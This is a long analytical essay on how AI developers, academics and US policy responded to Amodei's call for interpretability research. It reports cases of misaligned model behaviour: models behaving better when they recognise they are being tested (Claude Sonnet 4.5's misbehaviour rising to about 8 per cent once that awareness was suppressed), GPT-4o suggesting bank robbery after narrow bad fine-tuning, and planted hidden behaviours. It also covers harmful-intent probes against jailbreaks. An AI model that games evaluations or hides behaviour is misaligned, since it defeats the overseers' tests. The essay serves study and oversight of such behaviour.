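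The 6 per cent covers alignment and evaluation as well as interpretability, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). It isn't a firm upper limit on interpretability work, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The figure might therefore exclude interpretability research that also made Claude more useful.

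The figure covers a single week, from 13 to 20 July 2026, so it can't show whether Anthropic increased its effort after the essay. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of this research. Amodei recommends the field to academics partly because many parts of it don't need huge computing resources. The number of researchers working on interpretability at Anthropic, and how that number had changed since April 2025, would be better evidence.

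*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an outside count of AI companies' publications, found a "very robust downwards trend" in safety's share of Anthropic's output. Its author cautions that the company may just have begun to publish more about its products. The count also covers safety research in general, so interpretability research could have grown while safety's share fell. The count is better evidence about Anthropic's public image, which the author thinks rests mostly on the company's work from around 2023.

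Anthropic says it expects its measurements would change if AI companies coordinated on the pace of development. This suggests that competition influences how a company divides its resources. Amodei hoped competition would push rivals towards interpretability, but competition also gives every company, including his own, a reason to put computing power into its next model.

### Giving the tools away

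On 29 May 2025, five weeks after the essay, Anthropic released open-source software for tracing circuits. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version. Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), published in June, described how visitors could generate graphs on demand or upload their own.

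The software works on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The programming news aggregator daily.dev mentions studies of two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Anthropic was helping people explain its competitors' models within weeks of promising to use interpretability to compete with them.

Even after the release, only Anthropic can use the software to offer explanations of Claude's decisions, because tracing a model requires access to its parameters and Anthropic keeps Claude's private. But Google can use the same method to offer explanations of its own private models' decisions. It would have to adapt the software to systems far larger than Gemma-2-2b, and Anthropic's experience with large models may be worth more than the published code.

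The release undercut the threat if Amodei's aim was to win customers, because free tools make Anthropic's advantage easier to copy. If he wanted more research, the tools help by making it cheaper for rivals to respond. The investment in Goodfire has a similar effect, since Goodfire designed Ember to work with any company's models. A rival worried about losing customers could hire Goodfire instead of building a research team.

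The release and the rest of the essay, which asks the whole scientific community to take part, fit the first aim better. But openness is easy as long as explanations bring in little money. If customers began to pay well for them, Anthropic and its rivals would have a reason to keep their best tools secret, and the competition Amodei invited could delay the research progress he wanted.

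## What Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other developers said and did

Amodei had urged two rivals, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to invest more in interpretability, and both went on to publish a good deal of research on it. Much of that research might have appeared anyway, because both companies already had interpretability teams.

A rival's action counts here as a response to the essay only if it came after 24 April 2025, it departed from what the company was already doing, and someone at the company linked it to Amodei's call. Companies don't explain all their decisions in public, so the essay may also have influenced actions that don't meet these conditions.

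Neel Nanda's reply of May 2025 doesn't count as a response by Google DeepMind, because he wrote it in a personal capacity.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A month before Amodei's essay, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 on. In the essay, Amodei presented sparse autoencoders as one of the field's main breakthroughs.

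Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a March 2025 post. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. The team therefore chose a practical task that people outside the field care about and compared autoencoders with the simplest method of doing it.

The job was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by a jailbreak. The team used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and built two kinds of detector from the activations at one layer:

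$$s_{\text{probe}}=w\cdot x+b\qquad\qquad s_{\text{SAE}}=\sum_{i\in K}v_i f_i+c$$

The first is an ordinary probe, which gives a weight to every number in the list of activations *x*. The second uses only a small set *K* of the autoencoder's features *f*ᵢ. In both, training sets the weights and the constant, and a higher score means the request is more likely to be harmful.

The researchers expected the second detector to work better on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe can use everything in the activations, including accidental patterns in its training examples. A detector limited to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to rely on those patterns.

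They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some test requests only looked harmful. For example, one type quoted a dangerous instruction but only asked the model to list synonyms for its key words.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar requests, scoring about 0.999. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector using the best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector using about 20 features did well on new requests of a familiar kind but, contrary to the team's prediction, did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

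This is probably the source of the "99.9 per cent" figure that Nanda later played down in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The figure means that the probe ranks the harmful request first in about 999 of every 1,000 pairs. The share of harmful requests it catches is a separate measure, which depends on how high a score the developer requires before raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of them but also brings more false alarms.

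The autoencoder performed poorly partly because it lost information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals, the probe's performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training on chat conversations improved the autoencoders but closed only about half the gap. The team couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap was due to flaws in the autoencoders, because "harmful intent" may be a mixture of so many things that no small set of features could capture it.

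The autoencoder did help find a mistake in the data. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked only because all the questions were in the harmless examples. The team removed such clues before the final comparison. Removing them also helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have relied on them, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, found that simpler methods could uncover similar problems in a dataset.

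Smith and colleagues also mention an Anthropic experiment on biology-related misuse in which autoencoders had a slight advantage. That experiment used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered. This made little difference in Gemma, because the evidence of harmful intent seemed to collect at the end of the user's message.

Smith's team concluded that autoencoders had some uses but were unlikely to transform interpretability, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. The decision came before Amodei's call, so Google DeepMind was already changing course when he asked it to do more.

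### Finding unknown problems and detecting known ones

Later studies of sparse autoencoders disagree less than their titles suggest. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data whose true features they knew, because the true features of a real model are unknown. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reported that autoencoders can outperform simple methods at steering a model, although an earlier benchmark had found them worse.

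In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that autoencoders may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Nanda's team had reached much the same view. In the harmful-intent experiment, the autoencoder was outperformed at detecting a known concept but helped to discover an unexpected one.

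Discovery matters for Amodei's "MRI for AI" because it would have to reveal problems that nobody suspected. But if real models are anything like Korznikov's artificial data, an autoencoder could find some surprising things and still miss most of what is in the model.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's team announced its broader shift away from reverse-engineering whole networks around 1 December 2025. The shift had been under way for most of the year. Wiblin had already written, in his introduction to Nanda's earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

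According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, ambitious reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, both at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. Models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. The team thinks artificial general intelligence could arrive within two to five years, so it particularly values research that produces useful results soon.

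Its experience with autoencoders also played a part. In 2024 the team judged them by how closely they copied a model's activations while using only a few features at a time. It improved the copies but couldn't tell how good they needed to be for any practical purpose. Nanda said in a December talk that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

The team now starts from a long-term goal, which it calls a "North Star", and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, a suitable task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

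Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail to catch a model that lies strategically.

The team's main illustration is the audit in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Before this, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had been 0 per cent. Anthropic's researchers took two prompts, one telling the model that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction *v*, and then removed some of that direction while the model ran:

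$$v=h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{real}}\qquad\qquad h'=h-\alpha v$$

Here *h* is the model's activation, *h′* is the altered activation and α sets the strength of the change. This steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8 per cent. Autoencoders did no better than this single subtraction, despite years of work on them. The DeepMind team considered whether *v* might also contain something related to misbehaviour, which would have caused the rise by itself, but didn't think it did.

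The audit is good evidence for simple methods but weaker evidence for the DeepMind team's recommended process. Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic did the work, told the team that he finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. His group began by asking what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. The DeepMind team accepts that this worked, and attributes the success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where a curious researcher has a good chance of finding something interesting.

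Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. The team's members disagree about how much basic science to do, but they agree that part of the field should pursue it.

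*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, yet the pragmatic approach requires it to outperform less demanding methods that don't look inside. The paper argues that research then continues only if it scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

This would be a small loss if the only goal were to detect problems in current models, where a simple method that works is better. But if simple methods stopped working on more capable models, the field might by then have dropped the research it needed. As a partial answer, the DeepMind team says researchers can make a proxy task resemble the harder future case, for example by not reading the outputs of the model they are studying, as if it were too advanced for them to judge.

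The team's change of direction doesn't count as a response to Amodei's essay. It came after the essay but extended a shift that had begun earlier. In its written account, the team doesn't mention the essay and credits years of conversations with colleagues and outside researchers. It also denies that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google, which makes Amodei's competitive threat an unlikely motive.

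Anthropic's research clearly influenced the team, whether or not the essay did. The team used an Anthropic audit as its main example and thanked Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers for comments on a draft. Its new priorities, which include hidden goals and deception, brought it closer to Amodei's aims, but it moved away from the detailed maps of features and circuits that had made him optimistic.

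### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement, the same team released a large set of the tools it had stopped prioritising. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the release as the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab, to the company's knowledge. Making the tools required storing about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data. They have more than a trillion parameters in total, while the largest model they were built to help interpret has 27 billion.

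The release covers Gemma 3, a family of open models in five sizes, each with a basic version and a version trained for chat. It includes sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activations at one point in a model, for every layer of all ten models. It also includes transcoders, which try to predict the output of one part of a layer from its input, using only a few features at a time. Researchers can substitute a transcoder for that part of the model and trace how one feature leads to another.

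Some of the tools are cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had used to trace the path from Dallas to Austin. Their features can contribute to several later layers. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. For larger models, researchers have to combine single-layer transcoders, and the team warns that tracing circuits can take a very large amount of computing power.

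The team also tried to correct feature absorption, a known fault of autoencoders in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for dogs might be inactive on the word "poodle" because there is a separate feature for poodles. Someone using the dog feature to detect mentions of dogs would then miss the poodles. The new autoencoders reduce the problem with a training method named after Matryoshka dolls.

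Google DeepMind hopes outside researchers will use the tools to audit AI agents and to study jailbreaks, hallucinations and flattery. They could also look for differences between a model's written reasoning and its internal state. People had used the first Gemma Scope, from 2024, to study hallucinations and to identify information a model had but didn't reveal.

Gemma Scope 2 fails the test because of that earlier release. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* had already presented autoencoders for Gemma 2 as a way to help researchers build more understandable AI systems. Gemma Scope 2 is bigger and covers newer models, but it continues the same policy. It is still the most concrete evidence Google DeepMind has published of resources for interpretability since Amodei asked it to commit more. The team that released it had lost much of its enthusiasm for the main technique involved.

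### OpenAI and the "misaligned persona"

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI published its first major interpretability result since the essay. It concerned emergent misalignment, an effect that Betley and colleagues had discovered earlier. A model given extra training on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, may start to behave badly in many others.

In one example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice on maintaining cars, then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. The original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

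To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's base model, before any chat training, because they expected the relevant features to have formed by then. They then compared how active each feature was before and after the bad training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the conference paper on the work, calls this method "model diffing".

One feature became much more active after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. The researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most and found quotations from morally dubious characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain in a story. They named it the "misaligned persona" feature. They interpret this to mean that the model had learned to imitate such people from its original training text, and that the narrow set of incorrect answers strengthened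 this tendency.

Steering supported the interpretation. Turning the feature up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down reduced misbehaviour in the models trained on bad data. Misbehaviour almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information, so this feature can't be the whole explanation. Steering strong enough to cause misbehaviour also made some answers incoherent.

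Training the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score down to 0 per cent. This score is the share of the model's answers to a set of open-ended questions that another language model judged to be misaligned, so zero doesn't rule out misbehaviour in other situations.

OpenAI suggested that developers could build an early-warning system to monitor such features during training. This is close to what Amodei wanted, but the experiment was a favourable case. The researchers had caused the misalignment themselves and could see it in the model's answers, so they knew which models to compare. An early warning would be most valuable before anyone had noticed a problem. Amodei's warning against training on such readings would also apply.

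In a follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI looked for features with the opposite effect. It found that several features related to answering questions and giving advice can help realign a misaligned model, but turning down many of them in the original model did little to make it misbehave. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, whereas the persona features drive it.

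These results are consistent with Google DeepMind's poor ones. Smith's team used autoencoders to detect a concept it had chosen in advance, while OpenAI used them to find what had changed inside a model without knowing the answer beforehand. Nanda's team still recommends autoencoders for that kind of discovery.

Nanda's team also supervised work on a technique that could prevent emergent misalignment. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that developers sometimes can't remove a misleading pattern from their training data because every example contains it. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang left the data unchanged and removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during the extra training, so the model didn't learn to rely on those concepts. Amodei's caution about using interpretability in training applied to production models, not to experiments like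 this one.

OpenAI published its persona research eight weeks after the essay, but it had been working on sparse autoencoders since at least 2024. The company's announcement cites Betley's study as the starting point and doesn't mention Amodei. The research therefore meets only the timing condition.

### OpenAI's sparse circuits

In November 2025, a team at OpenAI took the more unusual approach of training new networks to be less tangled from the start, whereas most researchers try to untangle a finished network.

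In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a model with a design similar to that of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers forced the vast majority of its connections to have a weight of zero, leaving each neuron with only a few dozen. They then gave the model simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the network as they could without stopping it from doing the task.

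In one task, the model had to finish a piece of text in the programming language Python with the right quotation mark. Text that opens with a single quote has to close with one, and the same goes for double quotes. The circuit that remained was small enough to describe completely:

1. The model records single and double quotes in separate channels, which carry information from layer to layer.
2. Two neurons turn this into one signal that there is a quotation mark and another for which type it is.
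3. An attention component looks back past the text in between and copies the type of the opening mark to the end.
4. The model predicts a closing mark of the same type.

To check the explanation, the researchers removed the rest of the model and found that the circuit still did the task. When they instead deleted the circuit's few connections, the model failed. The Dallas graph, by contrast, described a stand-in for the real model and left out weak connections.

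Handling quotation marks is much simpler than deception, though. The team could only partly explain how the model works out the type of a variable in a program, a slightly harder task, but the partial explanation still helped predict the model's behavior. OpenAI adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

Size is the main obstacle. Removing more connections from a model of a given size makes it easier to understand but less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team's paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. The smallest Gemma 3 model, by comparison, has 270 million parameters.

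OpenAI sees two ways forward. Researchers could find more efficient ways to train such models, or they could use the technique to extract simple circuits from ordinary models. The second would be far more useful for examining models that people already use, and preliminary results in the ICML paper suggest that it may be possible.

Another 2026 study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, uses language models to help interpret individual connections across all of the training data. A connection that has one function in the quotation-mark task may have another elsewhere, so an explanation based on a single task can mislead. For example, a circuit that looks harmless in one task could still contribute to harmful behaviour in another.

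Of these projects, OpenAI's work on sparse circuits comes closest to meeting the test. OpenAI announced it well after the essay and presented the method as new. But the announcement doesn't mention Amodei and gives a different reason for the work. OpenAI already finds it useful to read a model's chain of thought, but considers relying on this completely "brittle" because the chain of thought may stop being informative.

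By then, the two companies Amodei named were pursuing different aims. OpenAI announced a long-term attempt to understand networks completely, and eighteen days later Google DeepMind's team explained why it had given up on that aim. This may be better for the field than both companies taking the same approach. OpenAI's research could eventually provide the stronger assurance Amodei wants, while Google DeepMind's is more likely to help with models released before 2027.

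### What developers examine before release

Interpretability helps safety most when developers use it on models they are about to release. Anthropic's system cards report experiments on the internals of new models, often to find out whether a model's good test results depend on it recognising that it is being tested.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind researchers went through a large set of transcripts from one stage of the training of Gemini 3 Pro, the company's flagship model of late 2025. They were looking for strange behaviour and wanted to learn whether that stage makes a model more aware of being tested. They found some evaluation awareness and signs of what they called frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". The safety report for Gemini 3 Pro briefly discusses the investigation.

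The Gemini investigation had a similar purpose to Anthropic's but used different evidence. Nanda's team counts reading transcripts as interpretability because it now uses the word for any attempt to understand a model's behaviour, including attempts that don't examine its internals. The investigation wasn't interpretability in the narrower sense that Amodei meant.

A review of transcripts alone would have missed the evaluation awareness that Anthropic found inside Claude Opus 4.7. But researchers can easily search huge numbers of transcripts, and they don't have to guess what a feature means.

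OpenAI has also relied more on what models write than on their activations. In November 2025, it called reading the chain of thought "immediately useful" and said that mechanistic interpretability had so far been less so. After the Hugging Face incident the following summer, its main remedy was better monitoring of chains of thought. The persona research shows that OpenAI can examine the internals of a large commercial model, but doing so routinely before each release would be a further step.

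### Joint papers and open models

Researchers at competing companies also work together. Sharkey and colleagues' review of the field's open problems had three authors from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind, Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Timing alone is poor evidence that a paper was a response to Amodei's essay. This review appeared in a journal in September 2025, five months after the essay, but Sharkey and colleagues had first released it in January, three months before the essay.

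The companies already exchanged ideas through shared papers, published methods and comments on drafts, which makes it harder to attribute any company's research to a single essay.

Other developers have helped by publishing their models' parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Bazzani and Mossing tested natural language autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Outsiders could not have run either experiment on a model whose parameters were secret. Mistral and DeepSeek also release open models that researchers can study this way.

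All four companies were publishing open models before April 2025, so the practice isn't a response to Amodei either. It's also weak evidence of how much interpretability research they do themselves. Open models mainly help researchers outside the big companies, who can use them to test a method without asking a developer for access. Microsoft is more directly involved through its partnership with Goodfire, but Goodfire didn't connect the partnership with the essay in its announcement.

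## The appeal to academics and the supply of public and philanthropic money

Amodei wanted people outside AI companies to work on interpretability too. He called it "a natural fit for academic and independent researchers" because it has "the flavor of basic science" and people can study many parts of it without huge computing resources. He wrote that some academics already worked on it, but that the field needed many more.

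He also invited scientists from other disciplines, especially neuroscientists. Collecting data from an artificial network is much easier than collecting it from a brain, and he expected some of the findings to be useful in neuroscience.

In the essay, Amodei asks for more people to work on interpretability, but he doesn't ask governments or charities to fund the research. His claim that the work is cheap is therefore important, because willing academics can't do much if the experiments cost more than a university can afford.

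Neuroscience and interpretability share some history. Sharkey and colleagues connect early studies of single artificial neurons with neuroscience's "neuron doctrine", which treats the individual neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. Researchers then found neurons in both brains and artificial networks that respond to several different kinds of thing, so a neuroscientist who moves into AI will find the problem of superposition fairly familiar.

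How much neuroscientists could bring back to their own field is less certain. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that don't recognise objects the way people do. Some recognise an elephant by its hide more than its shape, and some learned to identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Explaining such a model may reveal little about an animal's brain, so easy access to data is a safer reason to switch fields.

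### What a university can afford

Running a small model is cheap. In the common format of two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes and much more expensive equipment.

Small models are also enough for a lot of useful work. For example, researchers discovered that a small network used Fourier transforms to do modular addition. Even researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have tested their methods on small open models.

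Building interpretability tools can cost far more than running the model. Suppose a model has 4,000 activations per token at one layer, and a researcher stores each in two bytes. One token then takes 8 kilobytes, and a billion tokens take 8 terabytes for that layer alone. Training an autoencoder for every layer of several models soon requires the resources of a large company.

Shared tools remove much of this cost. A graduate student can download Gemma Scope 2, which would have been hard for any university to build. University teams can also use Anthropic's circuit-tracing software instead of writing their own. Amodei's claim about computing power is therefore truer now than when he made it.

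Access is a harder problem than cost. Universities can't buy access to Claude's parameters, so outsiders can develop a method on Llama or Qwen but can't find out whether it works on Claude. Results from small models don't always carry over to larger ones. For example, the tests of natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B would have shown less on Claude Opus 4.8. Only Anthropic could have examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

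DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to fill this gap with a programme called AI Forge. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which announced the programme's next phase, quotes its manager, Matthew Marge, as saying that some research "requires both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work", which neither companies nor universities can easily do alone. He was promoting a scheme to give universities large-scale computing and advanced models, so he had reason to stress the need. But he is probably right about the work Amodei cares about most, checking the most capable models for problems. That work is expensive, even though "many parts" of interpretability are cheap, as Amodei wrote.

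### The workshop that ICML turned down

In a footnote, Amodei complained that mechanistic interpretability sometimes met "substantial cultural resistance in academia". As an example, he cited reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major conference in the field, had rejected a very popular workshop on the subject on "seemingly pretextual grounds". If the reports were true, he wrote, the decision was short-sighted and self-defeating at a time when academics in AI were looking for ways to stay relevant.

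The workshop first took place at ICML in 2024. *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024*, the announcement, lists Max Tegmark of MIT among the organisers and Chris Olah among the speakers. The organisers welcomed software, datasets and negative results as well as ordinary papers, which made it easy for people with small budgets to take part.

Amodei doesn't say what grounds ICML gave for the rejection. Neither the organisers nor ICML appears to have explained it publicly, so outsiders can't judge whether the grounds were a pretext.

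Competition for places could be enough to explain it. ICML warned people planning workshops that some proposals "follow all guidelines but still get rejected". It received about 150 proposals for 2025. The following year it received 247 and accepted 44, about 18 per cent (ICML, 2026). At that rate, popular workshops must often be rejected.

ICML also hosted a workshop on "Actionable Interpretability" in 2025. *Is interpretability for control or for science*, one participant's account, describes a panel discussion there in which someone asked how the field could appeal to outsiders, given that other researchers "often consider interpretability not that useful".

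Potts supports Amodei's broader complaint, reporting that responses to interpretability research "range from skepticism to dismissal". Some sceptics regard AI as engineering, where concrete results matter more than understanding. Others appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that scaling up simple systems always beats customised systems that draw on human knowledge. Potts replies that careful study of how models represent word position led to designs that can handle much longer texts, which scaling up the old design would not have achieved.

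One of his suggestions for winning over more colleagues is to "diversify away from AI safety". That is awkward for Amodei, whose case for the field rests mostly on safety. It also suggests that some of the resistance is to how supporters present interpretability rather than to the research itself. None of this shows that hostility determined the outcome of the 2025 proposal.

The setback was brief, and by July the organisers were inviting papers for a second workshop, at the NeurIPS conference (*Call for Papers Open!*, 2025). That workshop attracted over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. ICML accepted the third workshop for July 2026.

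### More papers, but how many more researchers?

Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. This looks like the influx of researchers Amodei wanted, but it may have other causes. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the 2026 workshop's programme chairs, notes that submissions to the major AI conferences are also growing roughly exponentially and that AI tools have made papers much easier to produce.

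The chairs often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. They ran every paper through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and found that AI-written text had become more common with each workshop. Pangram measures only writing style, so a high score doesn't prove that the research was bad or that AI did the research. But the chairs also rejected 59 papers before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the paper cited works that didn't exist.

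Single-author papers rose from about 9 per cent of submissions in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2026, or from about 13 papers to about 190. They account for more than a quarter of the total increase. The share of papers whose first author was also first author of at least one other submission tripled, from about 6 to 19 per cent. Both groups contained more AI-written text than average, so the number of papers overstates how many people joined the field.

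By 2026, Pangram classed 17 per cent of reviews as entirely AI-written. Arditi and his colleagues found 24 heavily AI-written papers with at least one human review and one AI review. The AI reviews rated them 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, but it suggests that a workshop relying on AI reviewers would find it harder to filter out weak AI-written papers.

The workshop still accepted good work, and over 90 per cent of the papers it spotlighted had AI-written text in less than a quarter of their passages. The field has probably grown since the essay, but the chairs don't try to separate the natural growth of a young subject from the effect of AI tools. The figures also can't show how many people joined the field because of Amodei.

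### The AI Action Plan

Some funders and universities were interested in interpretability before Amodei's call. Apollo Research put together the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. By late March, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and two other Stanford centres had submitted advice for the US government's forthcoming AI Action Plan. They asked the government to sustain federal funding for basic research and named interpretability as one of the areas that benefit.

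The government published the plan in July 2025, three months after the essay. One item is headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). It calls for "a technology development program led by DARPA" to advance research in these areas, in collaboration with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI.

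The plan's reasoning begins much like Amodei's. According to the passage quoted by Breaking Defense, technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". But the plan presents this unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". It calls for interpretability so that the government can use AI more widely, whereas Amodei mainly wants it so that developers can find out whether a model is safe to use.

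Under the item, agencies would also invite outside experts to examine AI systems in a series of "AI Hackathons", and the government would include interpretability in its next strategic plan for AI research. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the item, though its researcher Joe O'Brien also wanted the government to fund security and reliability research that industry neglects.

Amodei may have influenced the item, but he was far from the only possible source. Others had lobbied for a federal research programme, which his essay had not asked for. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had argued that the government should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations, and favour interpretable systems when it buys AI.

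### What AI Forge pays for

The DARPA programme became AI Forge. In January 2026 its organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from over fifteen military and intelligence agencies. That June they set out the resulting research agenda in a guide for universities, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). The guide quotes the Action Plan's item word for word as the basis for its priorities, so the programme is clearly linked to the plan. Amodei's essay could have influenced the programme only by influencing the plan.

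Five of the programme's fifteen research challenges concern interpretability, but some are very different from what Amodei meant. The closest to his meaning is to develop methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision, so that operators can "accurately predict, explain, and audit model behavior". Another is to trace failures that develop over many steps "without access to model internals". A third concerns how to check scientific results produced by AI that knows more than human experts.

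The guide also warns that automated explanations can be fluent but unfaithful and lead people to trust a system too much, so it calls for continuous checks on them. Such checks are sensible for tools like natural language autoencoders.

The grants are modest by AI industry standards. Marge's *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), a letter to universities, offered $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. The first round limited each project to $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's website. Goodfire raised enough from investors in February 2026 to fund a hundred projects of that size.

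The $1.5 million has to cover salaries, students and overheads. The programme provides computing separately, through cloud services or credits for using AI models. Credits that only let interpretability researchers send prompts to a closed model would not help them study its activations.

The application rules limit how much interpretability research the programme can support. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. MIT, for instance, had three authors on the review by Sharkey and colleagues, but it can submit only one proposal, which might not be about interpretability. The lead researcher must also be a US citizen or permanent resident. But the programme expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so other universities could use any tools they build.

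In late August 2026, sixteen months after the essay, the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Each project will run for twelve months from the award. A team that started in October 2026 would finish in October 2027, leaving Anthropic less than three months to use its results, even if its 2027 deadline means the end of that year.

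## The proposal for light-touch transparency rules

In his essay, Amodei asks governments to require AI companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic, for example, would publish its Responsible Scaling Policy and report on how it carries it out. But companies would not have to run any particular test, and a company that did no interpretability work could comply by saying so.

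Amodei didn't want a stronger rule because the practice of interpretability was too immature. He wrote in April 2025 that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". A law based on his essay's list of breakthroughs might have required sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's researchers had just found worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests. His qualifier "at least at this stage" left room for compulsory tests later.

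Anthropic had already suggested this kind of transparency to a California task force on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Amodei noted that the task force had also mentioned some of these ideas. He thought the US government or other countries could adopt them too.

### From disclosure to a "race to the top"

Amodei expected companies to learn from one another's disclosures and outsiders to see which companies behaved more responsibly, creating what he calls a "race to the top". For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. After such a report, customers, journalists and a rival's staff can ask whether the rival has checked its models for the same thing. If the rival would be embarrassed to say no, it has a reason to start checking, and it can copy the published method.

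In October 2026 he told a critic, Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode, that this had always been Anthropic's strategy. In the post, which thezvi reprinted, he argued that Anthropic raises the bar for the whole industry by showing that companies can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better when its own models are at the frontier. The argument gives Anthropic a safety reason to do what its shareholders want anyway, so outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

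Companies can publish all this without a law, as Anthropic does. In a post on complying with California's rules, Anthropic says a law stops companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies.

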